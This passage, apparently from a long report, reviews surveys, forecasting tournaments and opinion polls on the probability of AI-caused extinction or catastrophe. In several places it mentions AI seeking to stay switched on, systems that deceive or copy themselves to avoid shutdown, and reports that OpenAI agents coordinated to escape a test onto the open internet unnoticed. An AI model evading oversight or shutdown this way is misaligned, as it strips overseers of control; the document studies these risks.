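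### What the question assumes about the response

AI Impacts' main question does not mention laws, safety research or any other part of humanity's response, so it formally calls for an all-things-considered estimate. But AI Impacts did not ask respondents what they assumed, and some may have imagined the present course continuing.

Other questions in the survey do fix some assumptions. Respondents estimating when machines will outdo people at every task must assume that science continues without serious disruption. The question about "extremely bad" outcomes concerns the effects of such machines, so it assumes that someone builds them. This removes most of the uncertainty in P(D) in the previous section's formula, so a careful respondent who doubted that anyone would build such machines should give a higher number here than on the main question. Yet both questions had a median of 5% in 2023.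 Respondents may have been nearly certain that such machines would come, or they may have paid little attention to the condition.

The organisers of a public event at Harvard University adapted the main question and added the condition that AI developed "unimpeded". Before the event, the audience gave a mean of 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2% in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The paper lists several possible causes of the gap besides the added word. People who attend an event on AI risk are likely to be worried about it already, the audience chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and they answered more than two years later. The gap therefore can't be attributed solely to removing humanity's response from the question. Isolating that effect would require giving the two wordings to random halves of the same group.

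### The dispute over framing

Critics say that the questions push up the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* set out this objection after the 2023 results appeared. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence who had declined to take part after reading the questions, said that asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

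Grace answered critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which covers the 2023 survey in most detail. Her main reply on framing is that the survey includes several differently worded questions about extinction. Each respondent randomly receives one of three versions: the main question, one about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, or one that adds a 100-year limit. All respondents also get the separate question about extremely bad outcomes. In 2023, three of the four medians were 5% and the fourth was 10%, so the result does not depend on one wording. Grace also notes that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction.

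This is a good answer to the charge that one loaded question produced the result. It is a weaker answer to the broader charge, because all four questions raised the idea of extinction. The answers were also logically inconsistent. The median of 10% came from the second version, about losing control, which is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. It cannot be more probable than all the ways combined, yet respondents gave it a higher number. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but two random groups from the same population should not differ in this direction if they are reasoning carefully. Mentioning a specific cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine.

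A related worry is that people who write "5%" may mean something far smaller. In one experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, respondents saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace replies that a researcher who really believed the probability was 0.0001% would type 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. She also observes that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers than those who have not. If the high answers were careless, more thought should lower them. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows which format is more accurate.

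### Who answers

The other common objection is that worried researchers are more likely to take part. In 2023, 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted responded, and in 2024 about 10% did. Low response rates are normal for surveys of this size. A 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but suggested that the rate would be around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The results could still be biased, since the people who didn't respond might think differently.

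AI Impacts tried to keep worried researchers from being overrepresented by describing the topic in its invitation as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, and by paying respondents about $50 each. About 95% of the people who began the 2023 survey finished it, so unconcerned researchers were not giving up in large numbers when they reached the questions on extinction. Grace calculated that the median estimate would still have been 5% if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had belonged to the least worried group.

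Her best evidence comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Only 10.3% called the topic a particular interest, which is roughly an upper limit on the share of safety researchers in the sample. When AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median was again 5%, so activists did not produce the result.

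That test does not cover people who refused, as Dietterich did, because they thought the subject was silly or harmful. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined to say why, and 2 of the 12 who answered said one of their motives was to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Twelve people are too few to support an estimate. If every researcher who didn't respond would have given less than 10%, the share of all invited researchers who gave 10% or more would be about 5%, not 51%. Nothing suggests that the bias is anywhere near that large, but a smaller one could easily account for part of the change between 2023 and 2024, when the response rate fell by a third.

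There are also biases in the other direction. People who studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and gave higher median estimates when they did. Portfolio reports that the survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from. People who think AI is dangerous may never enter the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may contain too many people who are optimistic about AI's potential. A more basic problem, it adds, is that experts have no track record of predicting human-level AI, so nobody can check how accurate their probabilities are.

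Grace accepts that the experts' predictions are inconsistent and should be treated as rough estimates. She defends the more modest conclusion that the survey disproves the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and the evidence supports her on this. It remains unclear whether the true median is 3% or 10%, and how much of that figure refers to everyone dying, because the question combines extinction with disempowerment.

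### Why few researchers name extinction first

A survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers seems to contradict AI Impacts. Only 3% named existential risk in response to an open question about their main concerns, according to Portfolio. Judging by its size, this appears to be the 2025 survey by Cian O'Donovan and colleagues, which Grace uses as a comparison in her *FAQ*. She considers its methods worse because its response rate was 4% and outsiders cannot check how its population was selected.

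The two results could both be accurate, because the surveys measure different things. AI Impacts asks how likely an outcome is, while people tend to answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 10% over an indefinite future and still worry more about fake videos, which already exist. AI Impacts' own results show the same ordering. In 2024, 83% of respondents considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern for the next thirty years, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

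The 3% figure may better predict what researchers will do. Someone who assigns a 10% risk when asked, but otherwise rarely thinks about it, is unlikely to change jobs or lobby a legislator because of it. The AI Impacts median therefore shows that researchers would not dismiss a warning, but it is little help in estimating how many would take part in a response.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find the source of their disagreement. They fell into two broad groups, one that saw AI as a tool that people can control and another that saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Of the respondents, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but many did not know the arguments behind that concern. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems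 with very different goals will all tend to seek things like staying switched on. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

Field's result could mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, in which case concern will spread as more people learn them. It could equally mean that people who already worry seek out the arguments. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Knowing a term also does not mean finding the argument behind it convincing; LeCun, for example, knows the arguments well and rejects them.

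### Specialists in AI safety

People who work on reducing the risk give much higher numbers. In February 2026, organisers surveyed attendees of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was two and a half times that of the latest AI Impacts survey, even though only the summit question had a deadline.

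These people have probably thought about the subject more than almost anyone, but they selected themselves. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% has little reason to devote a career to it or attend such a meeting. The group would therefore give high estimates even if its members had learned nothing from their work that others don't know. Estimates may converge too in a small community whose members read and trust each other. The published figures also cover only people who consented to publication, so they don't show what the others thought.

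Because the specialists are self-selected, the 25% is a poor measure of expert opinion in general. They could still be right, just as vaccine researchers are not wrong merely because people who doubt vaccines seldom enter that field. Their arguments have to be judged on their merits. The survey also helps in judging the response, because these specialists know the most about current safety work, and half of them still see at least a one-in-four chance that it and everything else will fall short.

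### Experts' estimates with and without mitigation

Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland came closest to asking directly about humanity's response. In late 2025, they questioned 272 specialists from 37 countries (MIT Sloan, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*, June 2026). The panel included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers, so it knew more about how institutions behave than the AI Impacts sample did.

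The team used the Delphi method, which forecasters often choose when there is little hard data. Each expert rates the risks anonymously, reads the others' reasons, and can then revise the ratings. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Over three rounds, the panel considered 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons and the concentration of power. For each risk, the experts judged the likelihood of harm between 2025 and 2030 at different levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this first for business as usual and then assuming that people adopted cost-effective measures to reduce the risk.

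*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that five risks remained above 10% with mitigation: dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; environmental harm; inequality and unemployment; and concentration of power. Many risk-management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

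| | Business as usual | With cost-effective mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Risks with a more than 10% chance of catastrophe | 18 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Risks with a more than 5% chance of catastrophe | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Dangerous capabilities | more than 10% | more than 10% |

Thirteen risks drop below the line in the first row, but this count can overstate the effect of mitigation because it would include a risk that fell only from 11% to 9%. In the second row, six risks started at 10% or less and still ended above 5%, so mitigation cut each of them by less than half. The experts evidently expected these measures to reduce all the risks without eliminating any of them by 2030.

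The dangerous capabilities category is the closest to the concerns of people who fear extinction. It covers AI systems that become able to deceive people, carry out cyberattacks, develop weapons or copy themselves. The panel placed it among the five most severe risks, and mitigation did not bring it below 10%. The panel also placed competitive dynamics, the race between developers and between countries, among the five, and so rated a failure of the response to AI risk as a danger in its own right.

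#### How far the threshold is from extinction

The study's threshold for a catastrophe is far below human extinction. An event counts if, for example, it kills more than a million people or causes more than $100 billion in financial losses. A million deaths would leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive. The financial threshold is lower still. It is less than a thousandth of annual world economic output, and Hurricane Katrina alone cost the United States more. This helps explain why the estimates for unemployment and environmental harm stayed above 10%, since AI could plausibly cause $100 billion of damage through either without threatening humanity's survival.

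News reports have blurred the distinction. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gave Hinton's 10% estimate for the death of all humans, then immediately described the study as finding a 10% chance of catastrophic harm without more safeguards. The article gave the threshold, but a reader could easily conclude that 270 experts had confirmed Hinton's number. The article also merged 18 separate estimates into one.

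The estimates are also hard to add up because the risks overlap heavily. An AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%, a figure few people would accept. With the overlap, the true total could be much lower. The format may also have raised the individual numbers. An expert who has no idea how bad a risk will be, and so spreads the probability evenly over five levels of severity, puts 20% on the catastrophic level. The comparison between the two situations is more trustworthy than either set of numbers alone, since the same experts used the same scale for both.

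#### Who would have to act

The panel also rated which groups were most vulnerable to the risks and most responsible for addressing them. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines responsibility as a combination of how far an actor ought to lead, how able it is to help, and how much it contributes to the harm. The experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable. They assigned most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

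The people with the most power to reduce the risk are not those most exposed to it, which is a reason to doubt a response that relies on self-interest. Voters can narrow this gap somewhat by putting pressure on governments, but they may not agree on what to demand. The experts did not agree either. When each named three top concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%.

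### What a survey would have to ask

The two situations in the Delphi study correspond roughly to b (the risk without an adequate response) and a (the risk with one) in the formula, though cost-effective measures may fall well short of an adequate response. The study does not report r, the chance that an adequate response will happen. An expert who thinks mitigation would halve a risk would give the same two numbers whether they were certain that governments would adopt it or certain that they would not.

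The AI Impacts survey has the opposite gap. Its respondents estimate a total that should already include r, but not what it would be with or without a response. Combining the two sources would not help, because they cover different people, outcomes and periods.

A survey could recover r by asking the same people for three estimates of the same outcome: the risk with an adequate response, the risk without one, and the overall risk. The first invented forecaster in the previous section would answer 1%, 15% and 2.4%. Her overall estimate is 12.6 points below her estimate without a response, and an adequate response would lower it by 14 points, so her confidence in the response is 12.6/14, or 90%. Answers like these from AI researchers would show whether the worried ones doubt that an adequate response will happen or doubt that it would work, and whether the calm ones are relying on a response.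 Their values of r would still be guesses about politics by people whose expertise is mostly in AI. Superforecasters, who give lower estimates of extinction risk than AI experts do, have more practice at making such guesses.

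## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Superforecasters earn their reputation in forecasting tournaments, where people assign probabilities to precisely worded events and receive a score once the outcome is known. The psychologist Philip Tetlock developed these contests after finding that many expert predictions are too vague to prove wrong. He ties each forecast to an objective measure, sets a deadline and waits for the result. Harford (2026) notes in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is of little use when the prediction is human extinction.

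The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock works, has tried to work around this problem. It scores people on questions that resolve within a few years, and it asks people who disagree about the distant future to debate each other and to say what evidence would change their minds.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI ran its first large study of this kind from June to October 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. They went through four stages:

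1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Participants joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, compared their reasoning and revised their forecasts.
3. FRI combined the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
4. Each mixed team read another team's written arguments before its members settled on their final forecasts.

FRI rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so FRI asked participants to predict each other's answers to long-range questions and scored those predictions. People who predict others' answers well also tend to do well on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether this holds for long-range ones. The method also rewards knowing what other forecasters believe, which is useful only if they are roughly right.

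The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling to 5,000 or fewer. The table gives the median probabilities for 2100 from the tournament's report, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, which FRI published in July 2023. The experts' figures for AI come from the AI specialists among them.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
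|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' median for a catastrophe from any cause was about twice the superforecasters', but their median for extinction caused by AI was about eight times as high. People who cite the tournament sometimes give only one group's estimate. IDM, for example, reported the tournament's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century as near 3%, which is the experts' figure. Neither of the tournament's definitions covers a future in which most people survive but permanently lose control to AI, so its estimates are not comparable with the AI Impacts medians for extinction or disempowerment.

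The participants exchanged millions of words over the four months, but neither side persuaded the other much. The organisers found this hard to explain if people were carefully weighing the evidence, and easier to explain if people look for support for what they already believe, especially when they won't soon be proved wrong. The organisers also found that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

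That pattern fits the organisers' explanation, but it would also appear if the worried participants were right. Someone who expects the danger to arrive with superintelligence in the 2040s would make unremarkable forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating other people's concern is harder to excuse. Effort may also have mattered, since one participant recalled that the tournament was a drag at times and that the prize money helped keep him going.

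Some forecasters with good records on ordinary questions are seriously concerned about AI. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong competitive record, gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming that no catastrophe of any kind happened before highly advanced AI existed. This does not directly contradict the superforecasters' 2.13%, because a takeover need not kill 10% of humanity. Samotsvety is also a small group whose members know each other, so they may share an outlook.

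### What would change each side's mind

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and a narrower subject. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, with 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the sceptics as nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts. FRI found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and through the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. The two groups therefore illustrate two positions but do not show how common either is.

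Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' median of 0.12%.

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, meaning events that would change their minds about the risk. FRI wanted cruxes that would resolve by 2030, so that the outcomes could settle part of the disagreement. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Theoretical arguments had not moved the sceptics, but they said a real demonstration would worry them. Years of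 progress without one would somewhat reassure the concerned group.

Even this crux would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. That figure is an average over both possible answers, weighted by how likely the participants thought each one was, so an event could change their views a lot and still score poorly because they thought it unlikely. The sceptics' best cruxes were about lethal technologies and power-seeking AI, while the concerned group's were mostly about progress in alignment research, so news that persuaded one group might not persuade the other. Familiar topics such as AI's effect on the economy mattered little to either group.

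The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was close to the kind of demonstration the sceptics had asked for. Hundreds of agents coordinated to reach the open internet without the researchers running the test knowing, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. But escaping a test does not show that a system could survive a determined attempt to shut it down, so a sceptic could reasonably say the crux remains open.

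#### The longer view

The two groups were much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Because the question changed both the period and the outcome, the answers can't show how much of the original gap was about timing and how much about severity.

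FRI traced the remaining disagreement to differences over four things:

- how long it will take for AI to far surpass people in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would be difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

The last of these is r in the earlier formula, the chance of an adequate response, but it is partly linked to the others. If far superhuman AI is a century away, societies have longer to learn from smaller failures. A sceptic may therefore be confident in the response mainly because she expects AI to develop slowly, and she should be less confident if it develops quickly.

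The groups also started from different assumptions about who had to prove their case. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and wanted strong evidence before predicting such a dramatic exception. The concerned group thought building something more intelligent than humans was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise. The groups' views barely moved during the project, and more discussion is unlikely to settle this difference. FRI found moderate evidence against the simpler explanation that they had misunderstood each other.

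The definition of catastrophe may also have hidden some concern about AI. It covered extinction and any collapse that kept the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. One reader who fears an AI takeover objected that only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes they expected from AI would qualify, because an economy run by AI might do very well. A sceptic's estimate of 0.12% on this question is therefore little guide to the chance that humanity survives without any power.

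### How accurate the forecasters have been

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could check 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them around the third percentile of tournament participants.

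This weakens a common reason for preferring superforecasters. The Wash Park Prophet blog post *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023) trusted their lower estimates on the grounds that they had a better record than domain experts. They may have a better record on the political and economic questions they are known for, but they had no such advantage in this tournament.

The experts did better on the AI questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three standard tests of AI systems and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

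| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave these outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results are weaker evidence than four independent tests would be, because the same rapid improvement in language models contributed to all of them.

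The experts may have expected more of new technology in general. They were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about green energy, which made them less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Both technologies are part of the response to climate change, a danger that almost everyone recognises, and both groups expected them to arrive much faster than they did. Two examples can't establish a rule, but they are a small reason not to assume that forecasters always underestimate responses.

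Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no relationship to their views about the distant future. When FRI divided them into four groups by accuracy, the best forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. The accuracy scores are therefore no basis for choosing between the 3% and 0.38% estimates.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and another that current trends would continue. Such rules do well on questions about rare events or slow trends, as many of these were. The no-change rule would also have an excellent record until the first global catastrophe, which it would fail to predict. Combining forecasts helped, with the group median about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. This is a good reason to give less weight to any one person's p(doom), including a Nobel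 laureate's.

Later results show the same underestimation. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, while AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be too slow. Most forecasters expected AI to manage tasks that take a skilled person three hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. But they correctly predicted that AI would not yet have much effect on employment or economic output. Todd belongs to one of FRI's panels and admits that his own forecasts were mostly too slow.

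These errors concern the technology, but they also affect the response, since faster progress leaves societies less time to prepare.

### The 2026 panel

FRI now regularly surveys a much larger group. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced the panel, known as LEAP, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. It includes 339 experts as well as superforecasters and members of the public. Most of its forecasts fall far short of the imminent superintelligence that heads of AI companies warn about. The experts also disagree widely. Differences between them account for about half the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half.

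Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel about an AI-caused catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for two scenarios: a slow one in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one in which it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work by then. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' medians without either assumption, and Insider.gr gives the superforecasters'.

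| Chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The superforecasters' figure for 2100 has barely changed since 2022, while the experts' has fallen from 12% to 5%. The drop probably reflects a change in who was surveyed rather than experts becoming less worried. In 2022 FRI recruited experts in fields related to existential risk, whereas LEAP recruits leading people in AI more generally, most of whom don't specialize in catastrophic risk. The gap between experts and superforecasters, which seemed very large in 2022 and 2023, therefore depends heavily on which experts take part.

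FRI's summary gives the public's median estimate only for a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The public put the chance at 35%, experts at 62% and superforecasters at 70%. Although superforecasters gave the highest estimate here, their estimate for a global catastrophe is less than half the experts'. They seem to expect accidents that either stay limited or lead people to prevent worse ones.

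The same question provides a check on the MIT Delphi study, in which experts gave each of 18 risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. LEAP's experts put the chance of the smaller event by 2050 at 62%, and thought that if it happened by then, there was a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. That implies about a 15% chance of any such event by 2031. A 15% chance for all AI harms combined is hard to reconcile with more than 10% for each of 18 kinds, even though the Delphi panel also counted harms that are hard to express in deaths or dollars, such as severe damage to democracy. The LEAP result therefore adds to the suspicion that the Delphi study's individual estimates are too high.

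The panel answered before the Hugging Face break-in and the alarm in September, so its members may be more worried now. FRI has also begun to ask AI models for forecasts, which it can update as often as it likes. On 10 September, the median forecast of four leading models was 0.47% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. These forecasts are higher than the experts', perhaps partly because the models had information about the summer's events. The forecasts also varied a lot, from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050. An AI model matched superforecasters on FRI's ordinary test questions in July 2026, but for both, skill on those questions may not carry over to forecasting extinction.

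### How the expected response enters these forecasts

The forecasts for slow and rapid progress each assume a pace of AI development but not a particular human response, so they still include whatever action the forecaster expects. The panel's written reasons give some idea of what action its members expected. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach the 10% threshold. Some of those with low estimates thought that smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before the threshold was reached. One optimist wrote that deaths on this scale would probably involve human decisions even if AI played a supporting role, which implies that people could decide differently.

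Confidence in humanity's response can rest on several mechanisms, each with a weakness. Operators can shut down a dangerous system, but only if they notice the danger in time, and OpenAI's researchers did not know that their agents had broken into another company. Accidents can prompt new safeguards, as long as the early accidents are small and the safeguards are in place before the next generation of AI arrives. Businesses can adopt AI slowly, which leaves time to find faults, and Todd's evidence that AI has had a limited effect on the economy supports this mechanism. But slow adoption by banks and hospitals offers little protection against a system that becomes dangerous inside the company developing it.

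The panel's median expert and median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected an early restriction pointed to European enforcement powers due to take effect in August 2026 and to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that AI was already dangerous enough to restrict. Those who expected a later one thought that voluntary restraint by companies would make state action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

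On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, but it shows that a government can act quickly against a particular model, at least when it sees a threat to national security.

The 50% figure also limits how much confidence in regulation can explain the low short-term estimates. Suppose that an adequate response by 2030 would require at least one such restriction. Then r is at most 50%, and the experts' total of 0.3% already includes at least an even chance of an inadequate response. The risk by 2030 without an adequate response, P(D) × b in the formula, is therefore at most 0.6% for the experts and, by the same reasoning, 0.2% for the superforecasters. These limits are approximate, because they combine medians from different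 questions, but they are low. The panel's low estimates for 2030 must come mostly from doubting that AI will be able to kill so many people by then, or from trusting responses other than a restriction on release. The forecasts for 2100 could depend much more on regulation, but the published medians do not show whether they do.

Asking for estimates of the risk under different policies would help. The white paper behind FRI's new dashboard includes some early forecasts of this kind by AI models. These forecasts call for caution because AI forecasters did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested them about a year ago. Researchers still think AI forecasters are worse at conditional questions than the best superforecasters, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

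### Whom an outsider should trust

Some critics distrust all such estimates, whoever makes them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, argue that putting numbers on vague fears makes them look more rigorous than they are. They support forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP. But they object that no validated model or method supports estimates of extinction risk, so a government that restricts people's freedom because of such an estimate cannot properly justify the restriction to those who disagree.

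The lack of validation is a serious problem for small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance each, and another gives each of them 0.1%. If none happens, the second forecaster looks better, but the first forecaster's estimates also gave that result a 37% chance. AI extinction is a single question, and even a hundred questions would barely distinguish two forecasters who disagree by a factor of ten.

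Governments still have to judge the risk even if they refuse to use numbers. Officials who take no action on AI because a 10% risk is unproven are acting as if the risk is small, which is also unproven. The estimates are better suited to showing that informed people consider the danger serious than to calculating exactly how much a safety measure is worth.

Averaging the two groups' estimates from the 2023 collaboration, 20% and 0.12%, does not settle much either, because two reasonable methods give results that differ by more than a factor of six. The ordinary average is about 10%. The geometric mean, which forecasters often prefer, is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, or about 1.5%.

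An outsider can do better by considering who is likely to be right about each part of the question. AI experts have earned more trust than superforecasters on the speed of AI progress, but even they underestimated it, so it is reasonable to expect somewhat faster progress than they do. For anyone who thinks progress is already close to LEAP's rapid scenario, its experts' 10% for 2100 is a better starting point than their 5%. The people who study very capable AI systems know the arguments about their danger best, but many of them entered the field because they were worried. Superforecasters can help here because they are in the habit of asking how often predictions of dramatic change come true.

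Forecasting humanity's response takes knowledge of institutions more than knowledge of AI. Superforecasters have some practice at this, because many of their questions concern politics and economics. But those questions are usually about what a government will do in the next year or so, and rarely about whether it will keep a difficult policy going for decades or whether the policy will work. Historians, political scientists and people who have run regulatory agencies may know more about that, though few of them have tested their judgment in a tournament.

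The 38 resolved questions barely tested people's ability to predict a response to AI. The panel's forecast of a government restriction by 2030 will be a better test, and people who do well on it will have shown some of that ability. Even then, blocking one release is far easier than controlling every developer who might build a dangerous system.

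## Opinion polls and experiments on the public

Politicians are more likely to restrict a rich and fast-growing industry if voters want them to. In polls from autumn 2026, majorities in several Western countries saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, and most Americans doubted that AI companies or their government would handle it well.

### How widespread the fear is

The largest of these polls ran from 13 to 15 September, a few days after Coxon's resignation. The British research firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries for the news organisation Politico. Respondents chose a phrase to describe the risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity. Depending on the country, 55% to 65% called the risk at least moderate, and 22% to 33% saw little or none. On average, 12% thought destruction almost certain. The United States, France, Britain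 and Canada were the most worried, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

About half of the respondents considered today's AI good enough and wanted to pause further development, from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. Dima (2026), in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*, adds that 53% of people in Britain and Canada would accept falling behind other countries for safety. American voters differed less by party on the danger than on whether to pause development. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 61% of Donald Trump's 2024 voters and 72% of Kamala Harris's saw at least a moderate risk, while 44% and 58%, respectively, wanted a pause.

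Other American polls that month had similar results. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm humans, and most wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 30% said American AI companies should stop work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said the companies should slow down.

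This majority existed before Coxon's warning. When Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults in October 2025, 53% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought the same of AI becoming too advanced for humans to control, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In May 2023, 61% of Americans believed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). These questions differ too much to show a trend. The share who think AI is harming society, which Reuters and the pollster Ipsos measure regularly, rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, but a change that small could be chance.

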